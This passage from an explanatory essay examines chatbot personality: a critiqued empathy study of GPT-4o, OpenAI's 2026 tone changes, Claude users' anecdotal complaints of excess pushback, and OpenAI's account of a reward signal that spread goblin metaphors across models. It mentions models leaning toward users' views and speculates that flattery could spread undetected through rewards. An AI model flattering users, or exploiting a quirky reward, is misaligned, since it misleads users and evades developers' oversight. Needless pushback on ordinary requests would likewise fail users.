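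The finding on empathy is also weaker than the title suggests. The system prompt told every model to be "warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". This could have hidden the difference users complained about, because a model that is cool by default may be warm when told to be. The test also used the API, where GPT-4o may not have matched the version people knew in ChatGPT, and GPT-5-mini isn't the main chat model that replaced it. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to score well above the others.

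The judge was a language model applying the rubrics of EmpathyC, a product of the company that the paper's first author founded. Nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The paper discloses both facts.

Even a perfect measure of empathy wouldn't prove that users are wrong to call the replies cold. A reply can recognise someone's feelings accurately and still sound impersonal. "Cold" may refer to humour, rhythm, length or the absence of a shared joke from an earlier conversation, and ten scripted messages can't capture those things.

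If two models are equally empathetic by an outside standard and only long-standing users of the older one find the newer one cold, their reaction probably comes from habit. Researchers could test this by showing long-standing users and newcomers the same replies without saying which model wrote them. If newcomers also preferred GPT-4o's replies, that would suggest the study's rubric had failed to measure a real difference between the models.

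### Changes of tone in 2026

Developers have kept changing how their chatbots talk since the GPT-4o protest. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22, 2026, then updated it on February 10 to sound more measured and grounded. Three days later, the company removed GPT-4o. On March 3 it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which had fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and said the change reflected user feedback. Less than two weeks later, it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" that tempt people to keep chatting.

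Daily ChatGPT users therefore saw four changes in tone in under eight weeks, not all in the same direction. Removing caveats gave people something they had long asked for. Removing teasers gave up a device that could have kept them talking, in line with the Spec's rule on engagement. OpenAI's descriptions of these changes include no measurements, but they suggest that a chatbot's manner can still change. Making small changes under the same product name seems much easier than removing a model people know by name.

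Some Claude users complained during 2026 that newer models push back more and misread requests, though these complaints are so far only anecdotal. If they are right, Anthropic changed behaviour its users were used to and continued in that direction, which would be evidence against a strong form of lock-in.

The available measurements give the complaints only limited support. The Claude models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, including Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, all gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Opus 5 and Fable 5 refused very few of the mental-health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych*. But neither test covers the situations people complain about most, such as a long coding session in which Claude questions an instruction, and a model that agrees too readily about money could still be tiresome when working on software.

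"Misreads intent" is also ambiguous, because the model may have misunderstood the request or may have understood it and raised an objection the user didn't want. People accustomed to agreement are especially likely to mistake a justified objection for a misunderstanding. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving successive Claude models the same everyday requests and asking independent raters whether each objection was warranted.

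### How the goblins spread

Traits can also persist because training passes them on, whatever users expect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case, tracing how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in metaphors.

OpenAI began to investigate after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company had introduced a friendlier manner partly to please GPT-4o's admirers, but it evidently annoyed other people. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

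The numbers looked harmless until the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the optional Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per reply there as elsewhere.

The cause was a reward signal intended to make the Nerdy personality playful. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the signal only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without them. For example, if mentions doubled from one in 50 Nerdy replies to one in 25, they might also have doubled from one in 4,000 ordinary replies to one in 2,000.

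OpenAI describes how such a habit can then reinforce itself:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins.
2. The model produces more answers with goblins in them.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for further training.
4. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered a Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction told the model twice not to mention goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they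 were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

The models' output alone would have shown an early quirk, references to goblins, surviving several releases and outlasting the option that created it. The quirk could persist without anyone being attached to it. Flattery could spread in the same way if rewards for a friendly optional personality also changed the default one. OpenAI hasn't reported such a case, but one would be much harder to find because staff can't search for unearned praise as they can for the word "goblin".

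This possibility complicates the case for selectable personalities, because keeping a very warm option for those who want it may require training that affects everyone else. Using only a system prompt would avoid this but give developers less control over the result.

Once the developer understands the problem, an inherited trait is easier to remove than a behaviour kept in place by lock-in. With goblins, OpenAI could remove the reward and clean the data without weighing the loss of subscribers, and the main obstacle was that the next model was already in training. For users who had grown fond of the goblins, OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against them.
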